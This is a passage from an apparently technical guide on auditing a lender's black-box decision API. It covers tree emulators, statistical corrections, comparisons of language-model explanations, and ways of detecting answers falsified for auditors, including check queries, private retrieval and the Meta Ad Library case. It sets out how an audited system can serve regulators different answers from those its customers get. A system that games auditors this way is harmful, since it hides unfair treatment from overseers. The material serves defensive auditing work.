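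The margin also relies on a bell-curve approximation, which is inaccurate when disagreements are very rare. If the sample contains none, the formula gives a margin of zero, wrongly implying that the true disagreement rate is exactly zero. In that case, the regulator should use the 3 / n limit.

If the regulator has only part of the population on file, the tree's approval rates are uncertain as well. With 50,000 applications per group, achieving a 2-point margin takes about 640 queries per group instead of 580. With only 5,000 per group, the uncertainty in the tree's rates can reach 2 points by itself, in which case no number of queries would be enough.

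A tree can even make the estimate worse. *PPI++* (2023) notes that inaccurate predictions can give wider intervals than the direct answers alone. For the lender, this happens when the disagreement rate in a group exceeds the variance of the decisions. At an approval rate of 60% the variance is 0.24, so almost any sensible tree helps. At 98% it is about 0.02, and a tree with 3% disagreement does harm. *PPI++* solves this with a weight, λ, on the predictions:

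corrected rate = λ × tree's rate in the file + average of (lender's answer − λ × tree's answer) in the sample.

Setting λ to 1 gives the full correction, while setting it to 0 ignores the tree and uses only the direct answers. The method chooses λ based on the data. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) describes a version that puts the weight on the correction instead, so a weight of 0 returns the tree's uncorrected rate. An auditor should avoid that version, because any weight below 1 leaves part of the tree's bias in the result.

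### The cost of fitting

The 1,160 queries in the example don't include the ones used to fit the tree, which is why *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* considers learning a copy inefficient. The two invented lenders from the previous section show how much this matters. For each number of fitting queries, the table adds the random queries needed to correct the gap to within 2 points, assuming that the disagreement rate is the same in both groups:

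| Queries used for fitting | Total, lender 1 | Total, lender 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5,100 | 5,100 |
| 1,000 | 3,500 | 4,500 |
| 2,000 | 3,500 | 4,900 |
| 4,000 | 4,900 | 6,600 |
| 8,000 | 8,700 | 10,500 |

Direct sampling would take 9,600 queries. For either lender, the audit takes the fewest queries if the regulator stops fitting the tree after one or two thousand, when it still disagrees with the lender on between 4% and 9% of applicants. If the regulator uses 8,000 queries for fitting, the audit of lender 2 takes more queries in total than direct sampling. A rough tree is therefore good enough for measuring the gap, but explaining the lender's decisions requires a more faithful one.

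The queries used to fit the tree are more worthwhile when the regulator has several questions. The regulator can use the same tree and the same answers from the random sample to estimate the gap between men and women, or between regions, and correct the tree's error in each, as long as the sample has enough people in each group. If the regulator uses those answers to improve the tree, they no longer provide an independent check, so the improved tree needs a new sample.

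### Searching for disagreements

Random tests tend to miss rare faults. If the lender's software mishandles one application in 2,000, there is a 47% chance that 1,500 random queries will all miss the fault. The regulator should therefore also look for applications on which the tree is likely to be wrong. It can submit applications that fall just on either side of the tree's thresholds, come from small groups such as the recently self-employed, contain unusual date formats, or get different answers from several well-fitting trees.

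Disagreements found this way are real, but the regulator can't add them to the random sample as if it had met them by chance. It can combine the two by dividing the population in advance. Suppose alternative trees give different answers on 7,000 of 100,000 applications. The regulator queries 300 random applications from those 7,000 and finds that its tree is wrong about 90. It queries 300 from the other 93,000 and finds no errors. The estimated disagreement rate is

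0.07 × 30% + 0.93 × 0% = 2.1%.

Finding no errors in the larger part shows only that the error rate there is below 1%, so that part could still add up to another 0.9 points to the overall error rate. Most further random queries should go to that part, even though all the errors found so far are in the smaller one.

What-if questions require using the tree on applications outside the audit population. Suppose the regulator asks how many of group B's refusals would become approvals if the applicants lived elsewhere. The tree's error bound for last year's applicants doesn't cover these altered applications. The regulator can send a random sample of them to the API and apply the same sample sizes and corrections as before.

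Some alterations produce implausible applicants, and *Rule of Thumb* warns that a model can behave in any way on unrealistic inputs, because its training data contained nothing like them. It is safer to consider only changes that leave each application similar to a real one in the file.

All these tests rely on the API's answers being genuine, so a tree fitted to falsified answers can still pass if the lender also falsifies the answers used for testing.

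### The same answers for different reasons

A tree can match the lender's decisions and still be wrong about which inputs affect them. To check, the regulator can change one input and compare the effect on both models. Suppose it takes 500 applicants from the listed postcodes whom both the lender and the tree refuse, and changes each applicant's postcode to an unlisted one. The lender's decision changes for 40 applicants and the tree's for 42, but only 15 applicants are in both groups. The tree is nearly right about how many refusals depend on the postcode, but wrong about most of the applicants whose refusals do.

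Researchers who copy models seldom compare the copy's explanations with the original's. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 13 studies that used explanations to copy a model. Researchers usually measure success by fidelity, accuracy and the number of queries, and only a minority of studies include a comparison of explanations.

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) made the comparison for eleven language models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, to find out when an open model, whose workings researchers can inspect, can explain a closed one. The results show how much agreement on answers can differ from agreement on reasons. They don't give the likely error of an emulator, because nobody had trained these models to imitate each other and none of them can be read the way a small decision tree can.

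The main test used 3,270 questions from BoolQ, a collection of true-or-false questions about short passages. For each question, the researchers recorded each model's log-odds of answering "true". Prediction fidelity is the squared correlation, r², between two models' log-odds. For attribution fidelity, they deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and computed r² between the resulting changes in the two models' log-odds. Over the 55 pairs of models, the median r² was 0.718 for predictions and 0.451 for attributions, and predictions agreed better than attributions in every pair. When they deleted single words instead of sentences, the median for attributions fell to 0.168.

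Random variation in the models' outputs explains almost none of this. Repeated runs of the same model agreed closely enough that r² could have reached at least 0.913 for any pair.

The comparison changes once the questions are separated by their correct answers:

| Questions compared | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
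| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Much of the agreement on predictions comes from agreement on which answer is right. Suppose two models both give log-odds around +5 to true statements and around −5 to false ones, with unrelated variations of about 2 either way. Among the true statements alone, or the false ones alone, one model's log-odds wouldn't help predict the other's, but r² across all the questions would still be 0.74. Comparing the changes in log-odds when a sentence is deleted avoids this problem, because the subtraction removes the starting level.

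Models therefore do not always agree more on answers than on reasons. Among questions that had the same correct answer and that both models got right, the models agreed more on reasons. But their high agreement on predictions was a poor guide to how similar they were in finer detail. The same can happen with a lender, since a tree can reach high fidelity largely by matching the obvious approvals and refusals.

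Prediction fidelity was still useful for choosing between models, because pairs that agreed more on predictions nearly always agreed more on attributions (rank correlation 0.94). Similar internal workings were less informative. Among the open models, attention to each part of the prompt was strongly correlated between models (median r² of 0.904), but one model's attention explained only 0.2% of the variation in another's attributions.

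Averages also hide large differences between questions. Chlenski and colleagues tested how well Qwen 2.5-14B, an open model, could identify the sentence in a passage that most influenced GPT-4o's answer. They ranked the questions by how strongly Qwen's answer depended on a single sentence. In the top third, Qwen picked GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 47% for the rest. Part of that success doesn't require a model, since choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question worked 63% of the time in the top third. Ranking the questions by Qwen's confidence in its answer didn't help identify where it would succeed.

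The method needs log-probabilities, so the researchers had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families, whose APIs don't provide them. The APIs of the closed models they did test returned only the 19 most likely options, so one of the two answers could be missing when a model was nearly certain of the other. For pairs involving GPT-4.1, only about 75% of the deletions had complete data, and the incomplete ones were those on which a closed model was most confident.

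If the answers to the same prompt vary between runs, an auditor without log-probabilities can estimate the effect of a deletion by sending both versions of the prompt repeatedly. This is expensive. If deleting a sentence lowers the chance of "approve" from 90% to 85%, measuring that drop to within 2 points takes about 2,100 answers to each version.

### The case for cheap language models as explainers

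Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, are more optimistic about using one language model to explain another. Methods such as LIME typically send the model 1,000 altered versions of an input to explain a single answer, so explaining 50 of GPT-4o's answers would take 50,000 queries and cost more than $100. They propose sending the altered inputs to a small, cheap model instead, and report over 90% of the fidelity of explanations made by querying the original model, at 9.5% of the cost.

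Liu and colleagues check the cheap model in two ways before using its explanations. For each task, they compare its explanations with ones computed directly from the expensive model on up to 50 inputs. They accept the cheap model if a statistical test shows with 99% confidence that the average fidelity of its explanations is at least 90% that of the direct ones. Then, for each new input, they use the cheap model's explanation only if both models give the same answer. Otherwise, they compute the explanation by querying the expensive model.

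Across the main experiments, 98.9% of the emulators that passed the first check met the 90% standard. The procedure repeats the test after every new input, which gives an emulator extra chances to pass by luck. A regulator should therefore set the number of inputs in advance.

The explanations were also useful in practice. In a film-review task, the researchers used them to remove harmful examples from GPT-4o's prompts, and its accuracy recovered to 94.0%. Accuracy was 94.2% when they used GPT-4o's own explanations and 87.1% when they deleted examples at random.

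These results are compatible with those of Chlenski and colleagues because the two papers define "fidelity" differently. Liu and colleagues measure how often an explanation correctly predicts the expensive model's answers to altered inputs. If 90% of the alterations leave the answer unchanged, an explanation that treats every part of the input as irrelevant would score 90%. Chlenski and colleagues measure whether two models' log-odds change by similar amounts, which is a harder standard to meet. Liu and colleagues also use the cheap model only where the two models agree, and in the BoolQ experiment, attributions were more similar when both models were right.

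Their measure suits someone who wants to shorten a prompt or find a bad example, because a wrong explanation shows up as worse performance. A regulator claiming that a lender's language model refused people because of a certain sentence has no such safeguard, so the regulator should query the lender's own model with that sentence deleted.

The second check is worth copying for any emulator, because a tree's path of questions explains the lender's decision only if the tree reaches the same decision.

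### When similar models give different explanations

The replication of The Markup's Amazon audit in *Rule of Thumb* involved more than the two models described earlier. Rawal and colleagues trained five models to predict which of two products Amazon would recommend first. One was a random forest with The Markup's settings, another was a forest with default settings, and three were logistic regressions. Two of the regressions included a penalty that shrinks weak effects, either to exactly zero (L1) or towards zero (L2). The table gives each model's accuracy and the share of total importance it assigned to some of its seven inputs, one of which was pure noise:

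| Model | Accuracy | Amazon brand | Product reviews | Sold by Amazon | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, The Markup's settings | 69% | 85.3% | 5.5% | 5.2% | 1.0% |
| Forest, default settings | 69% | 25.5% | 24.6% | 8.2% | 23.3% |
| Logistic regression | 71% | 65.0% | 4.2% | 17.7% | 2.7% |
| Logistic regression, L1 | 72% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Logistic regression, L2 | 69% | 58.7% | 3.2% | 24.5% | 1.8% |

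Amazon's own brands come first in all five models' importance rankings, but the rankings differ on nearly everything else. Some of the difference between the forests and the regressions comes from measuring importance in different ways. That can't explain the difference between the two forests, and the rankings still varied when the researchers applied a single method, SHAP, to all five models.

This is an example of the Rashomon effect, in which many models predict about equally well but work differently inside. The paper points out that a company under audit could dismiss a finding as a quirk of the auditor's model, or choose another model that favours the company.

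The paper's alternative, called RoT, uses only answers that the system has already given. It looks for a contribution from each input such that

system's answer ≈ F(constant + sum of the contributions of the known inputs),

whichever inputs happen to be known. F turns the sum into a probability. During fitting, RoT repeatedly hides a random selection of inputs, so each contribution has to be informative even when others are missing. An input is important if knowing it changes the prediction a lot. RoT also put Amazon's brands first, and often put "sold by Amazon" second, which the paper presents as a finding that the mimic models had missed. Two of the regressions in the table did give it second place.

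With RoT, the auditor still has to choose the curves and the rate at which to hide inputs. RoT's contributions form an additive model fitted to the system's answers, much like the models in the previous section, although the paper describes RoT as working without a mimic model. Under certain conditions the fitting has a single best solution, so two auditors who make the same choices will get the same result.

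RoT could also rank an input as important because it helps to predict a decision, even if it doesn't influence that decision. Suppose the lender uses income and ignores postcodes, but incomes are lower in some postcodes. The postcode will then help to predict refusals whenever income is hidden, so RoT could rank it as important. That may justify an investigation, but it doesn't show that the lender uses postcodes.

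A regulator that wants to keep its emulator can reasonably answer the Rashomon problem by reporting only what all adequate emulators share. None of the five Amazon models would count as adequate, since each was wrong about roughly three pairs in ten. Many different models can be 70% accurate, and a requirement of 99% fidelity would exclude most of them. Even so, brand matters most in all five. Its share ranges from 25.5% to 100%, so the models don't support any claim about how much it matters. They also don't support any claim about which input comes second.

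To apply this rule, the regulator has to look for models that contradict its finding. If its tree suggests that the lender penalises certain postcodes, the regulator can fit the most faithful tree it can find that doesn't use postcodes. If that tree passes the same fidelity test, the answers collected so far don't show that postcodes matter. If every such tree fails, the finding is stronger, though another kind of model might still pass without using postcodes.

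High fidelity can't show which of two inputs the API uses if they always go together in the file. Suppose everyone in the listed postcodes uses the same small bank, and no one else in the file does. A tree that splits on postcode and a tree that splits on bank would give identical answers for every applicant in the file, and both could have 100% fidelity. To tell them apart, the regulator has to test the API on applications that don't occur in the file, from people in the listed postcodes who use another bank and from customers of the small bank who live elsewhere.

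## Detecting answers falsified for the auditor

None of the tests in the previous section checks that the lender's customers get the same answers as the regulator. Suppose the lender answers the regulator's queries with a second, fairer model. This model approves 60% of group A and 57% of group B, while the model it uses for customers approves 60% and 52%. The regulator fits a tree to the false answers, tests it on fresh random queries and finds 99.5% fidelity. It then corrects the tree's estimate of the approval gap with direct queries and gets 3 points, plus or minus 2. Since the whole range is within the tolerance of 5 points, the regulator finds the lender compliant. The regulator made no mistake, but customers still face a gap of 8 points.

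### Why the API alone is not enough

Researchers call this kind of deception fairwashing. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that an auditor who has only the audit API can't detect it if the false answers meet the fairness threshold. An audit that no lender could pass would be pointless, so at least one set of answers to the regulator's queries must pass. An unfair lender can return that set, and the regulator then sees exactly what it would see from a fair lender.

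Sending more queries doesn't help, because the second model answers those too. Sending the same application twice doesn't help either, since the second model can be perfectly consistent. The proof assumes that the lender can recognise the regulator's queries and knows what the regulator is measuring. Both assumptions are realistic, since companies usually know when a regulator is auditing them, and a special API for auditors identifies every query sent through it as an auditor's.

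*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* describes an experiment that trained small neural networks to detect when a developer had reported a model's answer to a different input instead of its real answer. Across 1,500 small classifiers, access to the models' internals helped more than extra queries or a larger detector, which also suggests that the amount of data isn't the main obstacle. A regulator without access to the internals needs outside information about the answers customers get.

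### Meta's Ad Library

The best-documented real case, mentioned earlier, is Meta's deletion of scam advertisements that Japanese regulators were likely to find in its Ad Library, a database of advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Reuters reported it in 2025 from internal company documents, and Interaksyon reprinted the report in full as *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026). According to the documents, Meta knew that Japanese regulators were using searches of the library as a "simple test" of how well it dealt with scams. Its staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users of the library entered most often to find scam advertisements, then repeated those searches. One memo reported fewer than 100 such advertisements in the last week of the effort and none in the last four days. Japan did not introduce the advertiser checks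 that Meta had feared, and Meta went on to compile lists of keywords that regulators in other countries might search for.

A Meta spokesperson told Reuters that this was not misleading, because the company had removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library. The case therefore differs from a lender with a second model. The search results were true, but they no longer represented the scams on the platform. Looking up a known scam advertisement might not have exposed the problem, since a deleted one would be missing from both the platforms and the library. The regulators needed searches that Meta couldn't predict, or a sample of the advertisements that ordinary users were seeing.

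On 3 December 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements. The finding concerns Meta's risk assessment and its measures against scams, and doesn't mention the library searches.

### How many answers have to be false

A platform that fails an audit may need surprisingly few false answers to pass. Godinot and colleagues prove that

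false answers needed ≥ (true gap − tolerance) × queries in the smaller group.

Changing one answer in a group of 200 moves that group's approval rate by 1/200, or half a percentage point. A larger group needs more changed answers for the same shift, so the smaller group determines the minimum number.

In an audit with 400 queries, 200 from each group, a true gap of 0.15 and a tolerance of 0.05, at least 0.10 × 200 = 20 answers must be false to bring the measured gap within the tolerance. If the true gap exceeded the tolerance by only 0.01, two false answers would be enough.

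The regulator can look for false answers with check queries, whose true answers it already knows from another source. If m of the n answers are false and the regulator includes k check queries, Godinot and colleagues give the chance that at least one of them exposes a false answer as

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k,

where q is the probability that a check query looks like any other query to the platform. If the platform never notices the check queries, q is 1. Thirty of them then catch the 20 false answers with probability 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 0.79. If q is 0.8, the probability falls to 0.71. Two false answers are much harder to catch, with a probability of only 0.14. To raise that to 0.95, the regulator would need to know the true answers to about 310 of the 400 queries in advance, which would leave little reason to ask.

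The chance of detection depends on the share of answers that are false, and the minimum share is the excess gap multiplied by the smaller group's share of the sample. The total number of queries cancels out, so a larger audit doesn't make false answers easier to catch unless it includes more check queries:

| Gap above the tolerance | Smaller group's share of the sample | Minimum share of false answers | Check queries for a 95% chance of detection |
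|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 50% | 5% | 60 |
| 3 points | 50% | 1.5% | 200 |
| 3 points | 10% | 0.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 point | 50% | 0.5% | 600 |

The third row is for a regulator that picks its check queries at random from the whole sample, so only a tenth of them fall in the smaller group. Taking equal numbers from each group works much better. The amount of the gap that false answers can hide is at most the sum of the two groups' false-answer rates, for the same reason that a tree's error in the gap is at most D(A) + D(B). Hiding 3 points therefore takes rates that add up to at least 3%, and about 100 check queries in each group have a 95% chance of catching at least one false answer, however unequal the groups are in size.

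### Adding check queries to the error bound

The same calculation gives the regulator an error bound that covers both false answers and the tree's own errors. If k check queries in each group all come back correct, the regulator can be 95% confident that false answers are hiding a gap of at most 3 / k. Suppose the gap measured through the API is 1 point, with a margin of 2, so it is at most 3 points. If 150 check queries in each group are all correct, false answers could be hiding at most another 2 points, so the customers' gap is at most 5 points and the lender complies. Each of the two limits could be wrong 5% of the time, so the regulator can be at least 90% confident in the combined limit.

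A finding of compliance is much weaker without check queries, but a finding of breach needs them less. A lender has a reason to understate its gap and none to overstate it, so if the API shows a gap of 8 points, the real gap is unlikely to be below the tolerance.

These guarantees hold only if the check queries are a random sample of each group and the regulator is sure of the true answers. If 1% of the answers it has on file are outdated or mistyped, an honest lender has a 26% chance of at least one mismatch in 30 check queries and an 87% chance in 200. A decision letter from March may also differ from the API's answer in June because the lender has updated its model. Companies make mistakes too, and Godinot and colleagues mention a case in which errors in data that Facebook gave to researchers undermined published work. A single mismatch therefore justifies an investigation, but it proves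 deception only if the regulator can rule out innocent causes.

### Comparing the API with what customers receive

Garcia Bourrée and Le Merrer's paper offers a method that tolerates some innocent mismatches. The auditor collects one set of answers through the API and another from a source the platform can't tailor to the audit, such as the website ordinary users see. The two sources may record people differently, so the auditor also needs a matching rule that uses each user-side record to predict what the API should return. In a hiring system, for example, the API may have a field for gender while the website accepts only a CV, so the rule has to guess gender from the first name.

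If the platform is honest, mismatches arise only because the matching rule is wrong. The auditor works out how many to expect and sets a limit that an honest platform would exceed at most 5% of the time. With a rule that is 94.2% accurate and 127 comparisons, an honest platform would produce about seven mismatches on average, and 13 or more would count as evidence of manipulation. The auditor tests for manipulation separately from unfairness, because either can occur without the other and the law may treat them differently.

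The first experiment with this method used census data and a model that predicted high incomes for women at only 24% of the rate for men. The simulated platform falsified enough answers to raise that ratio above 80%, the legal standard in the experiment. The auditor used 127 of its 750 queries for comparisons with the user-side source and inferred gender from French first names with 94.2% accuracy. It detected the manipulation 70% of the time, though detection ranged from 37% to 80% depending on which answers were false. Using about 340 comparisons brought the detection rate close to 100% but left fewer queries for measuring the ratio. In a second experiment, with COMPAS data and an even more biased model, the auditor detected nearly all manipulation because the platform had to falsify so many answers.

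The lender in the running example has much less to hide. In equal groups, concealing 3 points takes false answers to only 1.5% of queries. If f is the share of false answers and a is the accuracy of the matching rule, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues give the share of comparisons that will not match as

mismatch rate = f × a + (1 − f) × (1 − a).

With an accuracy of 94.2%, false answers raise this rate only from 5.8% to 7.1%, which is hard to distinguish from chance:

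| Accuracy of the matching rule | Mismatches if the lender is honest | Mismatches if 1.5% of answers are false | Comparisons for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94.2% | 5.8% | 7.1% | 2,100 |
| 99% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 500 |
| 100% | 0% | 1.5% | 110 |

Improving the matching is therefore worthwhile before collecting more records. A regulator that has applicants' complete application forms can send the same details to the API without guesswork about names.

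The regulator also has to measure the matching rule's accuracy without the platform's help. Suppose the real accuracy is 99%, but the lender claims that 3% of answers will differ because its website rounds incomes. If the regulator accepts this, a mismatch rate of 2.5% looks normal. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a platform that influences the accuracy estimate can always hide its manipulation, however many answers the regulator compares. They recommend estimating accuracy from outside sources such as censuses and surveys.

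The user-side source must be trustworthy too. A website offers no protection if the platform also recognises the auditor there. Applicants who volunteer their decision letters are harder for the lender to anticipate, but they aren't a random sample, since people who feel badly treated may be more willing to take part. Some could be working for the lender. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) addresses a similar threat, in which the platform has recruited one of several auditors who pool their results. Its system, Auditopus, compares each auditor's reports with that auditor's own earlier ones rather than with other auditors' reports, so it doesn't penalise an honest auditor whose sample is unusual.

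### Using customers' answers in the emulator

A regulator may be able to collect a few hundred or a few thousand answers from customers, depending partly on its legal powers. That is often too few to fit and test a faithful emulator, but enough to correct one. The correction from the previous section works even if the emulator was fitted to false answers, as long as the correction itself uses genuine ones.

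In the example at the start of this section, the tree learned from the lender's second model and shows a gap of 3 points. The regulator obtains the real decisions for a random sample of customers and finds that the tree's mean residual is 0 in group A and +5 points in group B, because the tree approves 57% of group B and the lender actually approves 52%. The corrected gap is 3 − (0 − 5) = 8 points.

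The false answers don't bias the correction, but they increase the sample it needs. Suppose the tree disagrees with the real decisions for 3% of group A and 8% of group B. A margin of error of 2 points then requires about 1,030 customers from each group, compared with 580 when the disagreement was 3% in both. Without the tree, it would require about 4,700. The corrected gap is between 6 and 10 points, so the regulator can establish a breach without trusting any of the API's answers.

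Correcting the gap doesn't correct the tree, however. If the second model ignores postcodes and the real one penalises some of them, the tree will have no question about postcodes. The regulator can look for the missing rule by examining the customers for whom the tree is wrong, or by fitting a new tree to some of the genuine answers. With only about 2,000 of these, the new tree will probably be rough, but the regulator can use it to form hypotheses and test them on other customers' decisions.

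### Private knowledge of the right answers

An auditor without access to customers' answers may still know what a competent system should answer. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) study an auditor with a private set of cases labelled with the correct outcome. For a system that moderates social media, these might be posts that clearly break the rules or clearly don't. The auditor sends the cases to the API and counts the wrong answers. Answers falsified to close a gap will often be wrong, so the auditor treats an error rate above a chosen threshold as a sign of manipulation.

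A public dataset doesn't work for this test. The auditor's threshold defines a set of acceptable answers, and some of these must also pass the fairness test, or the auditor would know the platform was unfair before asking anything. A platform that knows the dataset and the threshold can therefore find and return answers that pass both tests. Keeping the data private prevents the platform from checking its false answers in advance, though it may still guess well because it has trained its own model on similar cases.

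Garcia Bourrée and colleagues derive the chance of detection by assuming that every model within the threshold is equally likely to be the platform's real one. The chance depends on how unfair the correct answers are compared with how much error the auditor tolerates. The test has no chance of detecting the manipulation if the correct answers already have no gap between the groups, and it is certain to detect it if the threshold is so strict that fair answers only just meet it. But an auditor can't simply choose a strict threshold, because an honest platform makes errors too.

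A realistic threshold can still let a lender falsify enough answers to hide most of a gap between groups. Suppose a lender answering honestly would get 15% of the regulator's cases wrong, and the threshold is 18%. The lender could then falsify 3% of its answers without exceeding the threshold, even if every one of them turned a correct answer into a wrong one. With two groups of equal size, that could reduce a gap of 8 points to 2. The lender may be able to falsify more than 3%, because some false answers will happen to correct real errors.

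The experiments support this. The tasks were to predict whether someone had a job, using US census data, and to predict attributes such as whether a person was smiling, using photographs of celebrities. Platforms could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points, often the model's whole gap, with some loss of accuracy. The researchers then set the threshold at the error rate of the best model they could train and increased the audit from 100 to 5,000 cases. The gap that a platform could hide without detection shrank to zero only for smiling. That task is easy, so competent models have similar error rates and the auditor can use a strict threshold. In the other three settings, platforms could still hide some of the gap even with 5,000 cases.

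Lending looks more like those three. The correct outcome is whether someone repays, which is hard to predict, takes years to observe and is unknown for applicants whom every lender refused. A high error rate could also mean that the lender's model is poor, even if the lender has not falsified its answers. The test is more useful for tasks with clear right answers, such as reading a date or recognising a forbidden image.

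When building an emulator, the regulator can mix its private cases into the queries it uses for fitting. A failed test then casts doubt on all the answers collected but doesn't show which are false, so the regulator can't just delete those and keep the tree. A passed test is weak evidence that the answers are genuine, and the regulator still needs check queries to quantify how much false answers could conceal. If it wants to reuse the private cases, it should also keep their labels secret afterwards.

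### Hiding which answers the auditor uses

Godinot and colleagues' own defence, R²esPIR, keeps the platform from knowing which of many answers will count. It works as follows:

1. The regulator and the lender agree on a large set of applications, the candidate set.
2. The lender answers all of them and sends the regulator a cryptographic fingerprint of the answers, which commits it to them without revealing them.
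3. The regulator secretly chooses some of the applications and retrieves the answers using private information retrieval. It sends an encrypted request, the lender computes on the request without being able to read it, and the regulator decrypts the result.
4. The regulator computes the gap from the retrieved answers.

The lender can't tell which answers the regulator has seen, and the regulator learns only the answers it retrieves. Limiting what the regulator learns protects the lender's model from copying, which may make companies more willing to accept the procedure.

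In tests on a 128-kibibyte database, each retrieval request took about a millisecond and used about 8 kibibytes of data. A file of 100,000 yes-or-no answers is smaller than the test database, so ten thousand requests would take about 11 seconds, plus the time the lender needs to answer the whole candidate set. Running the lender's model directly on encrypted applications would remove the need for a candidate set, but it is much slower and often requires changes to the model.

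In an ordinary audit, the platform can falsify only the answers that count towards the result, but here it would have to falsify answers throughout the candidate set. Godinot and colleagues tested the effect on seven combinations of dataset and protected characteristic, including credit card defaults, COMPAS and hate speech. They assumed that the platform's gap was twice the tolerance and that it recognised a fifth of the check queries. With 50 check queries, the chance of detecting manipulation rose from 68% to 90% for race in the COMPAS data, but only from 1.5% to 2.8% for language in the hate-speech data, where the smaller group made up 8% of the candidate set and the gap was only 0.8 points.

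The roughly doubled detection rates assume that a platform removes half of its gap in an ordinary audit but the whole gap when the audit set is hidden, as a safety margin against an unlucky sample. This assumption accounts for the improvement in all seven cases. If the platform removed half the gap in both kinds of audit, the number of false answers would grow with the candidate set but their share would stay the same, so a check query would be no more likely to expose one.

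Hiding the selection still helps, because such a platform would no longer be sure of passing the fairness test. In the earlier example of an ordinary audit, with 400 queries, a gap of 0.15, a tolerance of 0.05 and 30 unnoticed check queries, the platform has a 21% chance of passing the test undetected. If the auditor instead secretly selects the 400 answers at random from 2,000, and approval rates are near 50%, that chance is at most about 10%, however many answers the platform falsifies. If it falsifies few, the sample will often show too large a gap, and if it falsifies many, a check query will probably catch one.

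This advantage shrinks as the regulator retrieves more answers, because the gap in a large sample is close to the gap in the whole candidate set. Since an emulator needs thousands of answers, the candidate set should contain tens of thousands of applications, with plenty from each group. The protocol also can't stop a lender from running its second model on the entire candidate set. Only check queries or another outside source can reveal that.

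Secrecy also lets a regulator building an emulator choose its fitting queries actively, by looking up the applications on which its trees disagree, without showing the lender what it suspects. It should retrieve a separate random sample for testing and correcting the tree. Any altered applications it wants for what-if questions, such as the same person with a different postcode, must be in the candidate set from the start, ideally with enough other variations to hide what the regulator is testing.

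The commitment also lets the regulator add check queries after the lender has answered. If someone in the candidate set comes forward with a decision letter, the regulator can privately retrieve the lender's committed answer for that person and compare it with the letter. The lender can't revise that answer, although it can still change the model it uses for customers after the audit.

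## Models changed after the audit and emulators supplied by the platform

After the audit, the lender could replace its model with one that gives the same answer to every query the regulator sent. Nothing in the regulator's files would contradict the new model, but its approval gap could be very different. Suppose there are only eight applicants and the regulator has queried four of them:

| Applicant | Group | Stored answer | Model 1 | Model 2 |
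|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| 2 | A | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 3 | A | – | Approve | Approve |
| 4 | A | – | Refuse | Approve |
| 5 | B | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| 6 | B | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 7 | B | – | Approve | Refuse |
| 8 | B | – | Refuse | Refuse |

Both models match all four stored answers. Model 1 approves half of each group, so its gap is zero. Model 2 approves 75% of group A and 25% of group B, a gap of 50 percentage points.

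Both models are in the version space because they agree with every answer so far. A tree that reproduces all the stored answers is another member, so the gap measured on it depends on which member the regulator happened to fit. The emulator's error bound applies to the model that answered the test queries, but not to the model the lender runs next month.

### The spread of the gap

The regulator can measure how much room the stored answers leave for a different gap:

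spread = largest gap in the version space − smallest gap in the version space.

If the lender could use any model, the four applicants without stored answers could get any combination of decisions. The gap could then be anywhere from −50 to +50 points, a spread of 100 points.

In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof to within ε if every model in the version space has a gap within ε of the audit's estimate. The stopping rule described earlier achieves this by limiting the spread to 2ε. A later model that still agrees with the stored answers is in the version space, so its gap is also within ε of the estimate.

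An accurate estimate is not necessarily manipulation-proof. In Yan and Zhang's example, the model refuses everyone in one group, so the gap depends only on the other group's approval rate. With ε at 2 points, that other group has 5,000 people, and the auditor queries a random 2,500 of them. If the model approves 60% of the sample, the group's true approval rate is very probably within 2 points of 60%. But the lender can later decide the other 2,500 cases however it likes. Approving none of them would lower the group's rate to 30%, and approving all of them would raise it to 80%, a spread of 50 points.

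The guarantee takes a practical number of queries if the lender is limited to simple models. Suppose the lender commits to trees with 15 questions chosen from 40 possible conditions, as in the earlier learning-theory example. If a tree's disagreement rates with the target in the two groups add up to more than 2%, its chance of matching n random answers from each group is at most e^(−0.02n). With about 4,300 queries per group, this chance is small enough that the regulator can be 95% confident that no such tree matches every answer. Any tree that does match them all then has a gap within 2 percentage points of the target's. This takes about 8,600 queries in total, slightly fewer than the 9,600 needed to measure the gap directly, and the guarantee also covers any later tree of the same kind.

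### When the lender's model can fit anything

Most lenders would not accept such a limit. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* considers a platform whose kind of model can fit any set of answers, and proves that

spread = 2 − share of group A queried − share of group B queried.

One answer from such a model reveals nothing about its answers for anyone else. The gap is largest if, among the people the auditor didn't query, the model approves everyone in group A and refuses everyone in group B. It is smallest if the model does the opposite. Only the number of queries in each group matters, so no way of choosing whom to query beats random sampling with the same number in each group.

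Random sampling also does badly. If last year's applicants were 9,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B, querying half of each group would leave a spread of 100 points. Reducing the spread to 4 points, which would limit the error to 2 points, would take at least 9,640 queries, almost the whole population. A regulator that doesn't know what kind of model the lender uses is in the same position, because it can't rule out any model.

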